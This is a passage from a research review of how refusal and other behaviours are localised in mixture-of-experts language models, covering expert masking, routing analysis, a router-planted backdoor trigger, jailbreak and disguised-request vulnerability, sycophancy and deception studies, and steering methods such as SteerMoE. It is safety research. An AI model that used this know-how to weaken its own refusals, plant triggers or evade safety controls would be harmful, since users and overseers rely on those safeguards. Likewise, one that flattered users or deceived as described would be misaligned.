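Masking 12 random experts would probably have done little. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed experts that OLMoE's router had selected at single positions in a text. In the five early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight selected experts raised perplexity by less than 9% on average. The last layer was much more sensitive: perplexity rose by about 17% after removing two experts and 54% after removing seven. Given so much redundancy, a 22-point fall from masking 12 random experts would be surprising. Masking random experts that the router uses as often as the targeted ones would be a much stricter control.

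Engmann and colleagues also tested whether routing statistics can identify important experts. They applied four statistics, including how often the router selects an expert, in five layers of each of three models. For each of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, they removed the highest-ranked selected expert at 200 positions, then separately the lowest-ranked one, and compared the damage to the model's prediction. Removing the highest-ranked expert did not do reliably more damage in any combination.

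They measured word prediction on Wikipedia text and removed experts at one position at a time, so comparing sets of requests might still find experts that matter for refusal. But their result does mean that the counts in *SAFEX* are weak evidence by themselves, and that its argument depends on the masking.

The preprint's closest thing to a control is a test of its resampling step. Without that step, the method chose 15 experts in Qwen3 instead of 12, and masking them lowered refusal by only 7 points, from 93.6% to 86.6%. The researchers take this as evidence that resampling finds the right experts. The result also supports their main claim, because it shows that masking a dozen or so experts from such a ranking does not automatically lower refusal by 22 points. But a single alternative set can't show what masking equally busy experts would typically do. Removing this one step also changed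 the effect about threefold, so the apparent concentration of refusal depends heavily on how the experts are selected.

The drop in refusals could also be due to general damage to the models. The preprint and slides give no scores for the masked models' other abilities and do not assess the answers that replaced refusals. The preprint also does not say whether the researchers measured refusal on requests other than those they used to choose the experts.

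*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested refusal using steering instead of masking. It compared steering directions taken from "safety experts", which the router selects more often on harmful requests, with directions taken from randomly chosen other experts. The directions from safety experts weakened refusal significantly more in only one of the models, a version of gpt-oss. In the others, choosing experts by the difference in routing was not demonstrably better than choosing them at random. A later project, *MESA*, masked both random and safety-critical experts to test whether its training method makes models more robust.

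### A planted behavior with a proper control

Masking can give much clearer results when a behavior depends on a few experts. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, researchers planted a behavior in OLMoE by training only its routers. The model learned to give a chosen response whenever a trigger appeared in its input, and it still behaved normally on other inputs.

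Masking one expert in each layer, the one that the trigger made more active, cut the rate of the planted response from about 0.998 to about 0.23 across eight training runs. Masking matched experts as a placebo had little effect. Most of the drop came from masking a single expert in an early layer.

The fall of 77 points is far larger than any in the refusal experiments, and the placebo shows that it depends on particular experts. However, the researchers had created the behavior by changing the routers, so it was likely to depend on routing. Refusal, by contrast, comes from ordinary safety training, which can change any part of a model. Training can also be designed to concentrate knowledge in chosen experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this with hazardous knowledge so that an operator can remove it.

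The planted behavior also shows that routing counts alone can't establish that an expert causes a behavior. Before the router training, the router already selected the same expert more often for inputs with the trigger, but that expert did not yet produce the response. A researcher who only counted selections would have seen an association with the trigger both before and after the training.

### Are mixture-of-experts models easier to trick than dense ones?

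*SAFEX* also argues that dependence on a few experts makes mixture-of-experts models more vulnerable to disguised requests. When the researchers switched from plain to disguised requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate fell by 48.4 points, from 93.6% to 45.2%. The refusal rate of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the same family, fell by only 27.8 points, from 92.6% to 64.8%.

The two models have similar total sizes, but the dense model uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters on every token, while the mixture-of-experts model uses 3.3 billion. The dense model may recognize more disguised requests simply because it applies nearly ten times as many parameters to each token. The two models may also have had different safety training.

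In the self-published paper *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), Fang (2026) found that the same mixture-of-experts model resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B, a dense model with about as many active parameters. Requests disguised with fixed templates succeeded 6.9% of the time against the mixture-of-experts model and 17.7% against the dense model. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a request succeeded 20% and 44% of the time, respectively.

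Fang's comparison has the opposite weakness, since the mixture-of-experts model stores over seven times as many parameters as the dense model. No dense model can match both the total and the active parameter counts of a mixture-of-experts model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of having experts, and their opposite results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which dense model is chosen.

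Masking the response-control experts also lowers refusal less than disguising the requests does. If disguises worked only by keeping those experts out of use, the two drops should be about the same size, so much of the effect of disguises remains unexplained.

| Model | Fall from masking | Fall from disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.0 points | 48.4 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 22.4 points | 35.4 points |
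| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 20.8 points | 32.8 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 19.6 points | 23.8 points |

Masking experts weakens refusal almost as much as disguises do in Mixtral, but less than half as much in Qwen3. Disguises must therefore also weaken refusal in other ways, at least in Qwen3.

Fang found no identifiable safety experts in Qwen3, although routing differed between harmful and harmless requests. The router spread harmful requests over the equivalent of about 51 equally used experts per layer and harmless ones over about 68, as measured by entropy. Replacing the router's choices with random ones cut refusal from 100% to 8.4%, which Fang interprets as evidence that alignment lies in the routing. But using random experts would probably disrupt almost everything the model does, so the drop is weak evidence about refusal in particular.

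### A more spread-out pattern in Mixtral

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) concludes that safety-relevant routing is distributed across Mixtral and varies with depth. The study compared routing on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. It took 176 of Mixtral's 256 experts to account for 80% of the selections on the harmless prompts, and 174 on the harmful ones. If all experts were used equally, it would take 205.

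Siddiky also measured how strongly the model's prediction error responds to changes in each expert's router row. These gradients were much more concentrated than expert use: 94 experts accounted for 80% of the total on harmless prompts, and 92 did on harmful ones. Expert use was least even in the second quarter of the network, while the gradients were largest in the final layers. Eight of the ten experts with the largest gradients were the same for harmless and harmful prompts, so the experts the model is most sensitive to are mostly not specific to harm.

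Siddiky classified 216 of the 256 experts as shared between harmful and harmless prompts based on expert use, 22 as favoring harmless prompts and 18 as favoring harmful ones. When Siddiky used gradients instead, 245 were shared. These counts depend on thresholds that Siddiky chose after inspecting the scores, and ten prompts per group give only a rough estimate of each expert's use. Mixtral is also unlikely to have sharply specialized experts, since OLMoE's developers found that it used its experts quite evenly across domains. Finding mostly shared experts in Mixtral is therefore weak evidence about Qwen3, which has far more experts per layer.

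Siddiky then suppressed five experts at a time and compared how the model responded to 100 harmful prompts. A response counted as restricted if the model refused or otherwise gave no meaningful help.

| Basis for choosing the experts | Restricted before | Restricted after | Became unrestricted | Became restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert use | 24 | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| Gradients | 34 | 22 | 15 | 3 |

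The first two figures in the "before" column are both for the unmodified model, yet they differ by 10, as much as the first intervention's effect. The paired changes are more informative. If the intervention were equally likely to change a response in either direction, a split as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one as uneven as 15 to 3 less than 1% of the time, so the second result is unlikely to be chance. Incoherent answers were counted as restricted, so they can't explain the fall in restricted answers.

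Siddiky's experiment suppressed experts that were more active on harmless prompts, and this also weakened refusal. By the reasoning in *SAFEX*, the experts that matter for refusal should instead be active on harmful requests. One possible reason for the result is that refusal in Mixtral depends on so many experts that disturbing any important ones reduces it. The experiment can't establish this because, like the masking in *SAFEX*, it had no control that suppressed random or equally active experts. Masking had only a partial effect in both studies, and their conclusions differ more than their results.

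### Behaviors other than refusal

Researchers have studied almost only refusal at the level of individual experts. The most detailed exception is *THESIS-MoE*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to match the user's stated opinion. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without such an opinion and measured how far it shifted each model's preference toward the matching answer.

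To find the responsible parts, they swapped internal activity between the two versions of a question. If inserting a component's activity from the neutral version into the opinionated one reduces the shift, the component helps cause it. If inserting its activity from the opinionated version into the neutral one creates a shift, the component can produce sycophancy by itself. They kept only components that had stronger effects in both tests than a control of the same type. These tests are better than masking for finding causes, because they give each component realistic activity and don't bring in replacement experts.

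The search found a few experts in OLMoE and in IBM's Granite but none in Qwen1.5-MoE. In all three models, it found more attention heads (the parallel units of the attention step) than experts. The table also shows the effect of lowering the router's weight on experts associated with stated beliefs. The last column gives the score on grade-school math problems as a share of the original score.

| Model | Attention heads found | Experts found | Sycophancy removed by reweighting | Math score kept |
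|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 | 5 | 39% | 68% |
| Granite | 13 | 6 | 41% | 85% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 10 | 0 | 23% | 83% |

The search found no relevant experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, which Hassani and colleagues attribute to the model's shared experts, since these cannot appear in a comparison of routing. The search may also have had fewer chances to find any, because it had singled out only one mixture-of-experts layer in that model and three in each of the others.

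Editing what the components compute worked better than changing the routing. Subtracting only the part of their output that reflected the user's belief removed between 60% and 87% of the shift. Math scores stayed at 92% or more of their original level, while general knowledge scores fell to between 80% and 86%. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the method removed 87% of the shift even though the search had found no sycophancy experts, so these edits did not need individual experts. However, the comparison gives the edits an advantage because they acted only on the token where the model gave its answer. The reweighting evidently affected other tokens too, since it raised prediction error on ordinary text.

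The reweighting method came from research on social stereotypes. *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* (2026) found that routing changed when prompts mentioned demographic groups, but that shifting weight between experts gave only limited control over stereotyped answers. As with refusal, the differences in routing did not show where to intervene effectively.

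Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on narrow bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. Most of the evidence on it compares whole models. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, and found less misalignment in models that use a smaller share of their experts. But the models also differ in developer, size and earlier training, and three models would fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six. The researchers also fine-tuned specific experts on the harmful data. This tests whether those experts can spread misalignment, but not whether misalignment normally depends on them.

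Research on deception has so far shown when it arises in a model's reasoning, but not which experts are involved. *The Point of No Return* (2026) studied 100,000 reasoning traces from four models, including the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b, in situations where deceiving someone would be useful. The researchers cut each trace off after different sentences and sampled 50 continuations from each point to measure how often the model went on to deceive. The rate often stayed steady for a long stretch and then changed abruptly at one sentence. Those sentences would be natural places to test whether particular experts tip the model toward deception, but no published study appears to have done so. No study appears to have traced a model's awareness of being tested to individual experts either.

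## Is refusal decided by the router or inside the experts?

Masking shows that refusal can depend on particular experts, but it doesn't show what those experts do. The router might detect a harmful request and send its tokens to experts that specialize in refusing. Or it might send the tokens to the experts that usually process the request's topic, and the computation inside those experts might push the model toward refusing.

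### Two ways for a layer to produce refusal

Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one produce the vectors h′ and h at the same position. Let gᵢ′ and gᵢ be expert *i*'s mixing weights for them, which are zero if the router does not select the expert. The difference between what the layer adds to the residual stream in the two cases splits into two sums:

MoE(h′) − MoE(h) = Σ (gᵢ′ − gᵢ) · Eᵢ(h′) + Σ gᵢ · (Eᵢ(h′) − Eᵢ(h))

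The first sum comes from the change in routing, and the second from the change in what the same experts compute. In the introduction's example, the router gives experts 1 and 2 weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose it does so for both requests, and expert 1 outputs +1 along the refusal direction for the harmful request but 0 for the harmless one. The layer then adds 0.73 toward refusal with no change in routing. Now suppose instead that expert 3 always outputs +1, the other experts always output 0, and the router replaces expert 2 with expert 3 only when a request is harmful. If expert 3 receives expert 2's weight, the layer adds 0.27 toward refusal, even though each expert would give the same output for either request.

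The residual stream also carries h′ − h past the layer, so a model could refuse because of what attention or earlier layers computed, even if both sums contribute nothing.

If the router decides whether to refuse, a harmful request should use different experts from a harmless one on the same topic, and harmful requests on unrelated topics should share some experts. If the topic experts compute the refusal, routing should follow the topic regardless of intent, and removing an expert should weaken refusal mainly on the topics it processes.

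### Two measures of similar routing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, tested these predictions with three comparisons of routing, using two measures. One measure, expert overlap, takes the eight experts with the highest total routing weight in each layer for each of two texts and counts how many the texts share. The count is averaged over layers, so it runs from 0 to 8. Two random sets of eight would share an average of two experts in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 per layer, and 0.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128.

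Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the router's full set of probabilities. If the router gives expert *i* a probability of pᵢ in one text and qᵢ at the same position in the other, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical. With base-2 logarithms it reaches 1 when no expert has a positive probability in both texts.

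A small divergence does not guarantee that the same experts run. In the four-expert example, swapping the scores of experts 2 and 3 gives a divergence of only 0.016 but replaces one of the two selected experts. Swapping the scores of experts 1 and 2 gives a larger divergence of 0.13, yet the router still selects the same two experts.

### The same request with a refusal or an answer

For the first comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave a model a harmful request followed by either a refusal or a complying answer. They supplied both responses, so the model processed text it might not have generated itself. As a control, they compared refusals of different harmful requests.

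| Model | Overlap, same request | Overlap, different requests | Divergence, same request | Divergence, different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

Refusing and complying used nearly the same experts, while the control, two refusals of different requests, had fewer experts in common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the router selects experts by a request's meaning and that those experts can produce either response. The overlap evidence for this is weakest in Qwen3, where the control's overlap is lower by less than half an expert. The contrast is much clearer in Qwen3's divergence figures.

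The low divergence is surprising. OpenMoE found that routing depended strongly on the individual token, and refusals of different requests tend to use similar words, while a refusal and a complying answer use very different ones. Two refusals should therefore have more similar routing than a refusal and a complying answer to the same request. Including the request's tokens in the average would make the two runs with the same request look more alike, but Zhang and colleagues state that they counted only response tokens.

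This comparison also can't detect a decision that the router makes while the model reads the request. The models process text from left to right, so routing was identical in both runs until the response began. If the router had sent the request's tokens to refusal experts, later tokens could pick up the result through attention in both runs. The experiment is evidence that writing a refusal does not need its own experts, but it leaves open whether recognizing a harmful request does.

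### Changing the instruction, the topic or the intent

For the second comparison, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed text designed to induce a refusal to the start of harmless coding and translation requests. The prefix hardly changed the routing of the requests, but changing the topic changed it.

| Comparison | Overlap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with and without the prefix | 7.04 | 0.010 |
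| Translation, with and without the prefix | 7.68 | 0.035 |
| Coding and translation, both with the prefix | 2.93 | 0.338 |

*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same group, reports that the divergence between coding and translation was 0.415 without the prefix. So telling the model to refuse both kinds of request made their routing slightly more alike, but far from the same.

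The contrast in topic was unusually large. The coding tasks came from a set of Python problems and the translation tasks from a Cherokee–English collection, so the two groups probably differed in language and even in script. Experts in some models specialize in particular scripts, as OLMoE's developers found. An overlap of 2.93 therefore exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change of topic, such as from fraud to weapons. The prefix also tests whether the model obeys an explicit instruction, not whether it recognizes harm.

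The third comparison addresses the question most directly. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure and roughly the same topic. For example, a request to steal someone's identity became a request to obtain a legal identity. The average routing divergence within these pairs was 0.10, compared with 0.24 between random harmful requests and 0.23 between random harmless ones. Changing the intent therefore shifted routing less than half as much as changing the whole request.

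That shift is still three to ten times as large as the effect of the refusal prefix, so the router does respond to some difference between the two versions. The shift may not come from intent, however, because some of the pairs also change the topic. In one, a request about deceiving a boss became one about getting a good job. Such pairs make the effect of intent look larger than it is. The paper also lists only seven pairs, all handmade, so one or two unusual ones could noticeably change the average.

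Small differences in routing can still help identify unsafe requests. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, trained a linear classifier to recognize these requests from the router scores of models that process images and text. Blocking the requests it flagged reduced a Qwen3 model's safety error rate, which counts harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused, from 33.6% to 4.4%. Raising the router scores of experts associated with refusal reduced the rate only to 32.1%. As with the probes in *SAFEX*, the scores may reflect harm detected earlier in the model without causing the refusal.

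A tuning experiment gives more direct evidence that refusal is decided inside the experts. Zhang and colleagues changed the parameters of a few experts and found that refusal changed while routing stayed largely the same.

### Evidence that routing matters too

Other researchers find that refusal depends on routing, at least after further training. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions or on a mixture that included harmful examples. As training continued, the router's probabilities on harmful requests moved away from their original values, and the models gave more harmful responses. The two changes were strongly correlated, but both grew with training time, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that one caused the other.

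Kim and colleagues then penalized changes in routing on harmful requests during fine-tuning. In OLMoE, this lowered the share of harmful responses after training from 62% to 5%. They conclude that keeping the routing stable protects refusal. The penalty could also have worked through the residual stream, since a model can keep its router scores stable by keeping the vectors that produce them stable. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

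In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the router's role from that of the experts. They trained all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse disguised harmful requests, then made the trained model use the original model's routing while it read each request. The table gives the share of harmless responses for three types of disguise.

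| Model and routing | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| Trained model, its own routing | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained model, original routing | 61% | 54% | 55% |

Restoring the original routing removed between half and three quarters of the improvement. The rest survived, so training must also have changed something other than the choice of experts. Refusal is therefore not decided entirely by the router or entirely inside the experts, at least when it is learned through this additional training.

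Forcing a trained model to use another model's routing might also disrupt it generally. Severe damage would be more likely to produce nonsense, which is mostly harmless, so it probably doesn't explain the whole fall in harmless responses. But the experiment had no control in which the trained model used other unfamiliar routing. Liang and colleagues compare the result with a model in which they had retrained selected experts while keeping the routing close to the original. Its responses stayed harmless 94% to 96% of the time under the original routing. This is a weak control for disruption because that model's routing had changed much less.

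They also copied the retrained experts into the original model without changing its router, and the share of harmless responses rose from 10% to 74%. Expert parameters can therefore account for much of a refusal behavior. In the retrained model, restoring the selected experts' original parameters lowered harmlessness from 100% to 31%, while restoring randomly chosen experts lowered it to 92%. This contrast is less informative than it looks because training had changed only the selected experts, so restoring many of the random ones probably changed little or nothing. Because researchers deliberately trained these experts to refuse, the experiment also does not show where a developer's ordinary safety training puts the behavior.

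### How much of the signal one expert can reproduce

In dense models, the average difference between the residual stream on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction that strongly affects refusal. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson measured the effect of this whole-layer signal in three mixture-of-experts models as released by their developers, under three choices of system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request). They then tested how much of the effect they could reproduce with a signal calculated from a single expert's output.

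One expert's signal reproduced 78% of the whole-layer effect on average when the expert could come from any layer, and 54% when it had to come from the same layer and token position as the whole-layer signal. Combining the signals of all the selected experts at that location reproduced 61%.

Each percentage is the share of harmful requests answered with one signal divided by the share answered with the other. It does not subtract the requests that the unmodified model would have answered anyway, so the table also includes the score each model would get with no intervention, calculated from the reported rates and averaged over the three system prompts.

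| Model | No intervention | One expert, any location | One expert, same location | All selected experts, same location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 75% | 46% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23% | 72% | 20% | 36% |
| OLMoE | 55% | 89% | 97% | 78% |

In Mixtral, using one expert at the fixed location did no better than leaving the model unmodified. In OLMoE, it reproduced nearly the whole effect, but the unmodified model already answered about half of the harmful requests. Subtracting the unmodified models' rates lowers the averages from 78% to about 70% for a free location and from 54% to about 39% for a fixed one. The remaining gap between the two supports Marbut and colleagues' conclusion that the refusal signal is spread unevenly over several layers and experts.

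Marbut and colleagues calculated each expert's output for every token, including tokens that the router would have sent elsewhere. The 78% therefore reflects what an expert can compute from the residual stream, whether or not the model uses it, and does not mean that one expert normally produces most of a refusal. The researchers also chose the best candidate separately for each signal, so the percentages are not shares of one total, and in one case a single expert's signal had 112% of the whole-layer effect.

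Routing frequency poorly predicted which experts had a strong signal. Across the nine combinations of model and system prompt, the correlation between an expert's preference for harmful requests and its estimated effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Marbut and colleagues counted only the top expert for each token, which makes routing look more concentrated than it is. In gpt-oss-20b, the highest-ranked expert had 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so all four selected experts contributed almost equally. The researchers suggest that their counts may identify experts that detect harm, while the strongest signals come from experts that help produce the refusal.

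### What attention and earlier layers contribute

The whole-layer signal combines what earlier layers left in the residual stream with what attention and the experts added in the current layer. An expert's own signal contains only expert output, which helps explain the gap at the fixed location. But since experts can pass on what attention or earlier layers computed, the gap may understate how much refusal depends on the rest of the model.

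Without a system prompt, the two fixed-location signals reproduced 76% of the whole-layer effect on average, but with safety instructions in the system prompt they reproduced less than half. Some of the drop occurred because the unmodified models also refused more often with those instructions, but after subtracting the unmodified rates, the figure still falls from about 58% to 38%. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts store refusal learned in training, while attention brings in refusal from instructions in the prompt. They did not isolate attention to test this.

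*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tests six language models, distinguishing attention heads that detect harm from heads that push the model toward refusal. The experiment replaced the detection heads' output on a harmful prompt with their output on a neutral one and left all other computation fixed. In five models, this closed between 19.5% and 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution between the two prompts. The reverse replacement closed between 39.4% and 70.6%. In Llama 3, the first replacement had almost no effect, and the reverse had a weaker effect than in the other models. In most of the models, then, part of the refusal signal passes from the detection heads to the refusal heads.

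Attention can also oppose refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) traced refusal in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model by estimating how much each component raised or lowered the score of refusal words. In one late layer, the experts contributed an estimated +9.5 and attention −8.9. Much of the positive contribution came from that layer's shared expert and a handful of experts in slightly earlier layers. The shared expert runs regardless of which experts the router selects. These figures are estimated from gradients, not measured by removing components.

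### Why masking a topic expert can weaken refusal

Masking an expert can lower refusal even if the router has no special route for harmful requests. Suppose the router sends tokens about banking to one expert, whether or not the request is harmful. The expert adds facts about interest rates when a user asks an ordinary question about a loan. When a user asks for help with fraud, it adds similar facts and also moves the residual stream toward refusal. If a researcher masks this expert, a replacement less specialized in banking may not move the residual stream the same way, and the model could then refuse fewer fraud requests.

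The expert might affect refusal only indirectly, by supplying information that lets a later layer recognize the request as fraud. Removing the expert would then make the model worse at understanding the request, and so less likely to refuse it.

In both cases, masking should also harm the model's other abilities, which *SAFEX*'s preprint and slides did not measure. *RARE* repeated the masking in six models and found that harmful responses rose from 8.9% to 32.0% on average. Accuracy on 228 MMLU questions fell from 77.8% to 50.1%, and in Qwen3 it fell from 83.3% to 54.8%. This large loss suggests that the masked experts contribute to much more than refusal. It also resembles the damage Wang, Xu and colleagues caused by masking experts used across many subjects. Liang and colleagues left *SAFEX* out of their comparison because its code was not publicly available, so *RARE*'s repetition may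 differ from the original experiment.

Comparing the effects of masking an expert across topics could show whether that expert handles one topic or refusal in general. Masking a banking expert should weaken refusal of fraud requests much more than weapons requests, and it should also lower accuracy on harmless banking questions. Masking a general refusal expert should weaken refusal on both topics and leave harmless answers mostly intact. A refusal rate averaged over many kinds of request would hide this difference.

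### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would change the routing and the experts' outputs separately, without changing any parameters. It would use many pairs of harmful and harmless requests, matched in topic, length and wording except for the words that change the intent. In one condition, the model would process the harmful request with the routing recorded for the harmless one. In another, it would keep the harmful request's routing but replace the selected experts' outputs with what those experts compute for the harmless request. Hassani and colleagues swapped internal activity in a similar way to look for the causes of sycophancy.

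The three explanations predict different results for the harmful request:

| Main source of refusal | With the twin's routing | With the twin's expert outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to refusal experts | Refusal falls | Little change |
| Computation in topic experts | Little change | Refusal falls |
| Attention and earlier layers | Little change | Little change |

Refusal could fall in both conditions if the router and experts work together, as Liang and colleagues' results suggest they do in their trained model. Reversing the exchanges would show whether the same changes are enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Exchanging attention outputs would test the third explanation directly instead of inferring it from two null results.

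The routing condition also needs a control for the damage that any unfamiliar routing might cause. Researchers could adapt the method that Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) used in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* They kept four models frozen and compared the router's choice of experts for a token with alternatives that required the same amount of computation. They scored each choice by the probability it gave to the next token in a correct piece of reasoning. On tokens where the model was uncertain, they consistently found alternatives that scored higher than the router's choice. Scoring such alternatives by the probability of refusal would show whether the harmless twin's routing weakens refusal more than other routing that disrupts the model equally.

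## Can a model be controlled by steering or deleting experts?

An operator might be able to change a model's behavior through its experts even if those experts do not store that behavior. Researchers have tried both expert steering and deletion. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged, while deletion permanently removes experts or other parameters that hold unwanted knowledge.

### Four tests for a control method

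A better benchmark score does not by itself make a method a usable control. The method has to pass four tests:

- Size of effect: the model's written answers must change enough to matter, and more than they would if someone altered an equal number of random experts.
- Damage elsewhere: the model must keep its other abilities and still answer harmless requests.
- Unusual inputs: the change must hold on requests unlike those that researchers used to choose the experts, including requests from attackers who know about the method.
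- Reversal: someone who wants the old behavior back must not be able to restore it cheaply.

Whether expert steering passes the last test depends on who holds the parameters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can steer every request, and its users can't switch the steering off. Once a developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model with its original router. Expert steering therefore can't protect an open-weight model from a determined user, even if it does well on the other three tests.

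### How SteerMoE chooses experts

The best-known method is SteerMoE, which Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, built around pairs of texts that differ in one behavior. One of their target behaviors was faithfulness, which means answering from a supplied document instead of from memory. They gave a model the same questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. For each expert, they then compared how often the router selected it on the question's tokens:

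Δᵢ = (selection rate with the document) − (selection rate without it)

If the router selects an expert for 30% of tokens when the document is included and 10% when it is not, Δ is 0.20. SteerMoE promotes the experts with the most positive Δ and suppresses those with the most negative.

A ratio of the two rates would give more weight to rarely used experts than the difference does. An expert that goes from 0.1% to 1% of tokens has a ratio of 10 but a difference of only 0.009. On one faithfulness test, suppressing 500 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts raised the score from 81% to 97% when the researchers ranked experts by the difference, but only to 82% when they ranked them by a ratio of odds.

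For safety, each pair consisted of a harmful question with a refusal and the same question with an unsafe answer. The counts covered only the response. As in *SAFEX*, this method could pick out experts that help write apologies. In Qwen3, the word "Sorry" activates 45 of the 50 experts most associated with safe responses.

SteerMoE uses the rule from the introduction, which moves an expert's router score just above the highest in the layer or just below the lowest. Fayyaz and colleagues call this rule "soft" because the other selected experts keep a substantial share of the weight. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) calls the same rule "hard" because the router must select a promoted expert regardless of the token, and uses "soft" for adjusting an expert's original score.

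Suppressing an expert is a gentler change than promoting one, as both papers note. In Qwen3, a promoted expert takes one of only eight expert slots for every token, while suppressing an expert leaves 127 others to choose from. Fluency fell much sooner when Fayyaz and colleagues promoted experts than when they suppressed them, and they promoted none when steering Qwen3 for faithfulness.

### What SteerMoE improved

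Fayyaz and colleagues tested faithfulness with five sets of questions. In one example, a document states that Google developed the iPod, and the faithful answer is "Google". They added ordinary reading-comprehension questions to check general ability. The table shows each model's average across the five faithfulness tests. Phi-3.5-MoE is a Microsoft model with 16 experts per layer.

| Model | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Largest gain on one test | Reading comprehension before | Reading comprehension after |
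|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58% | 69% | 17 points | 95% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 67% | 14 points | 95% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57% | 64% | 16 points | 96% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 45% | 53% | 21 points | 98% | 95% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57% | 61% | 27 points | 95% | 88% |
| OLMoE | 63% | 66% | 12 points | 84% | 83% |

The paper's headline gain of 27% is Mixtral's result on a single test, where its score rose from 47% to 74%. The average gain over all models and tests was about 7 points. Mixtral also had the largest side effects. Its reading comprehension fell by 7 points, and it lost 21 points on a faithfulness test in which the model must recognize that the document does not contain the answer. Steering may have made Mixtral more likely to take an answer from the document, which helps only when the document has one.

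The headline safety gain of 20% also comes from a single case. When Qwen3 received harmful requests inside a well-known jailbreak prompt, steering raised its share of safe responses from 7% to 27%. Mixtral improved by between 3 and 14 points on four tests. The other four models already responded safely at least 93% of the time, so they had little room to improve. Steering did not make any model refuse more of the 100 harmless requests that contained alarming words, and fluency hardly changed.

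Anyone with access to a model's parameters can also use the method to make the model less safe. The researchers compared their chosen experts with random ones only when making the model less safe, so part of the improvement in faithfulness or safety could come from disturbing the routing in general.

### When steering changes probabilities but not the text

Raising the router scores of some experts can make certain words more likely without changing what the model writes. *What MoE Routing Controls* tested this in Qwen3. It recorded which expert in each layer usually processed the words for a concept, then raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the model wrote about something else.

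Steering worked well for controlling the format of the text. A colon in computer code often comes before the name of a data type, while a colon in a clock time comes before digits. When the researchers steered colons in code onto the experts used for clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%. When they promoted random experts by the same amount, the share was 2%.

Steering toward a topic had a much weaker effect. Promoting the experts for religion raised the total probability of religious words about sevenfold, but only from 0.12% to 0.83%. For money, the probability of related words rose to 3.6 times the level with random experts, but these words still made up only about 1% of the generated text. Of the nine concepts, only religion and money responded strongly.

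The researchers suggest that formats reinforce themselves. Once the model has written a digit, another becomes more likely even without steering. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. A word about money in a neutral sentence does not have the same effect on the words that follow.

Refusal may be more like a response format than a topic, since a model that has begun an apology tends to finish it. If so, successfully steering refusals would be weak evidence that steering experts can change what a model knows or how honestly it reasons.

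The effect of steering depends on an expert's weight as well as its selection. The religion expert raised the probability of religious words to 3.5 times the normal level when it ran with the weight a first-choice expert usually has, but it had no effect with an equal one-eighth share. The same kind of steering had no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which the researchers attribute partly to its shared experts.

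### Learned masks against long jailbreak conversations

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several turns so that no single message looks dangerous. te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, designed a form of expert steering for this problem. They first train a small network to read the router scores for a whole conversation, token by token, and predict whether the model will behave safely. They then search for a small set of adjustments to the scores that would make the network predict safe behavior, and apply those adjustments to the real model while it reads the user's messages. The new score is

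z′ = z + α · σ · s

Here *z* is the expert's original score, *s* is its learned adjustment, σ is the usual spread of scores in the layer, and α sets the overall strength. The adjustments are the same for every token. (The paper calls this "activation steering", but it changes router scores and not the residual stream.)

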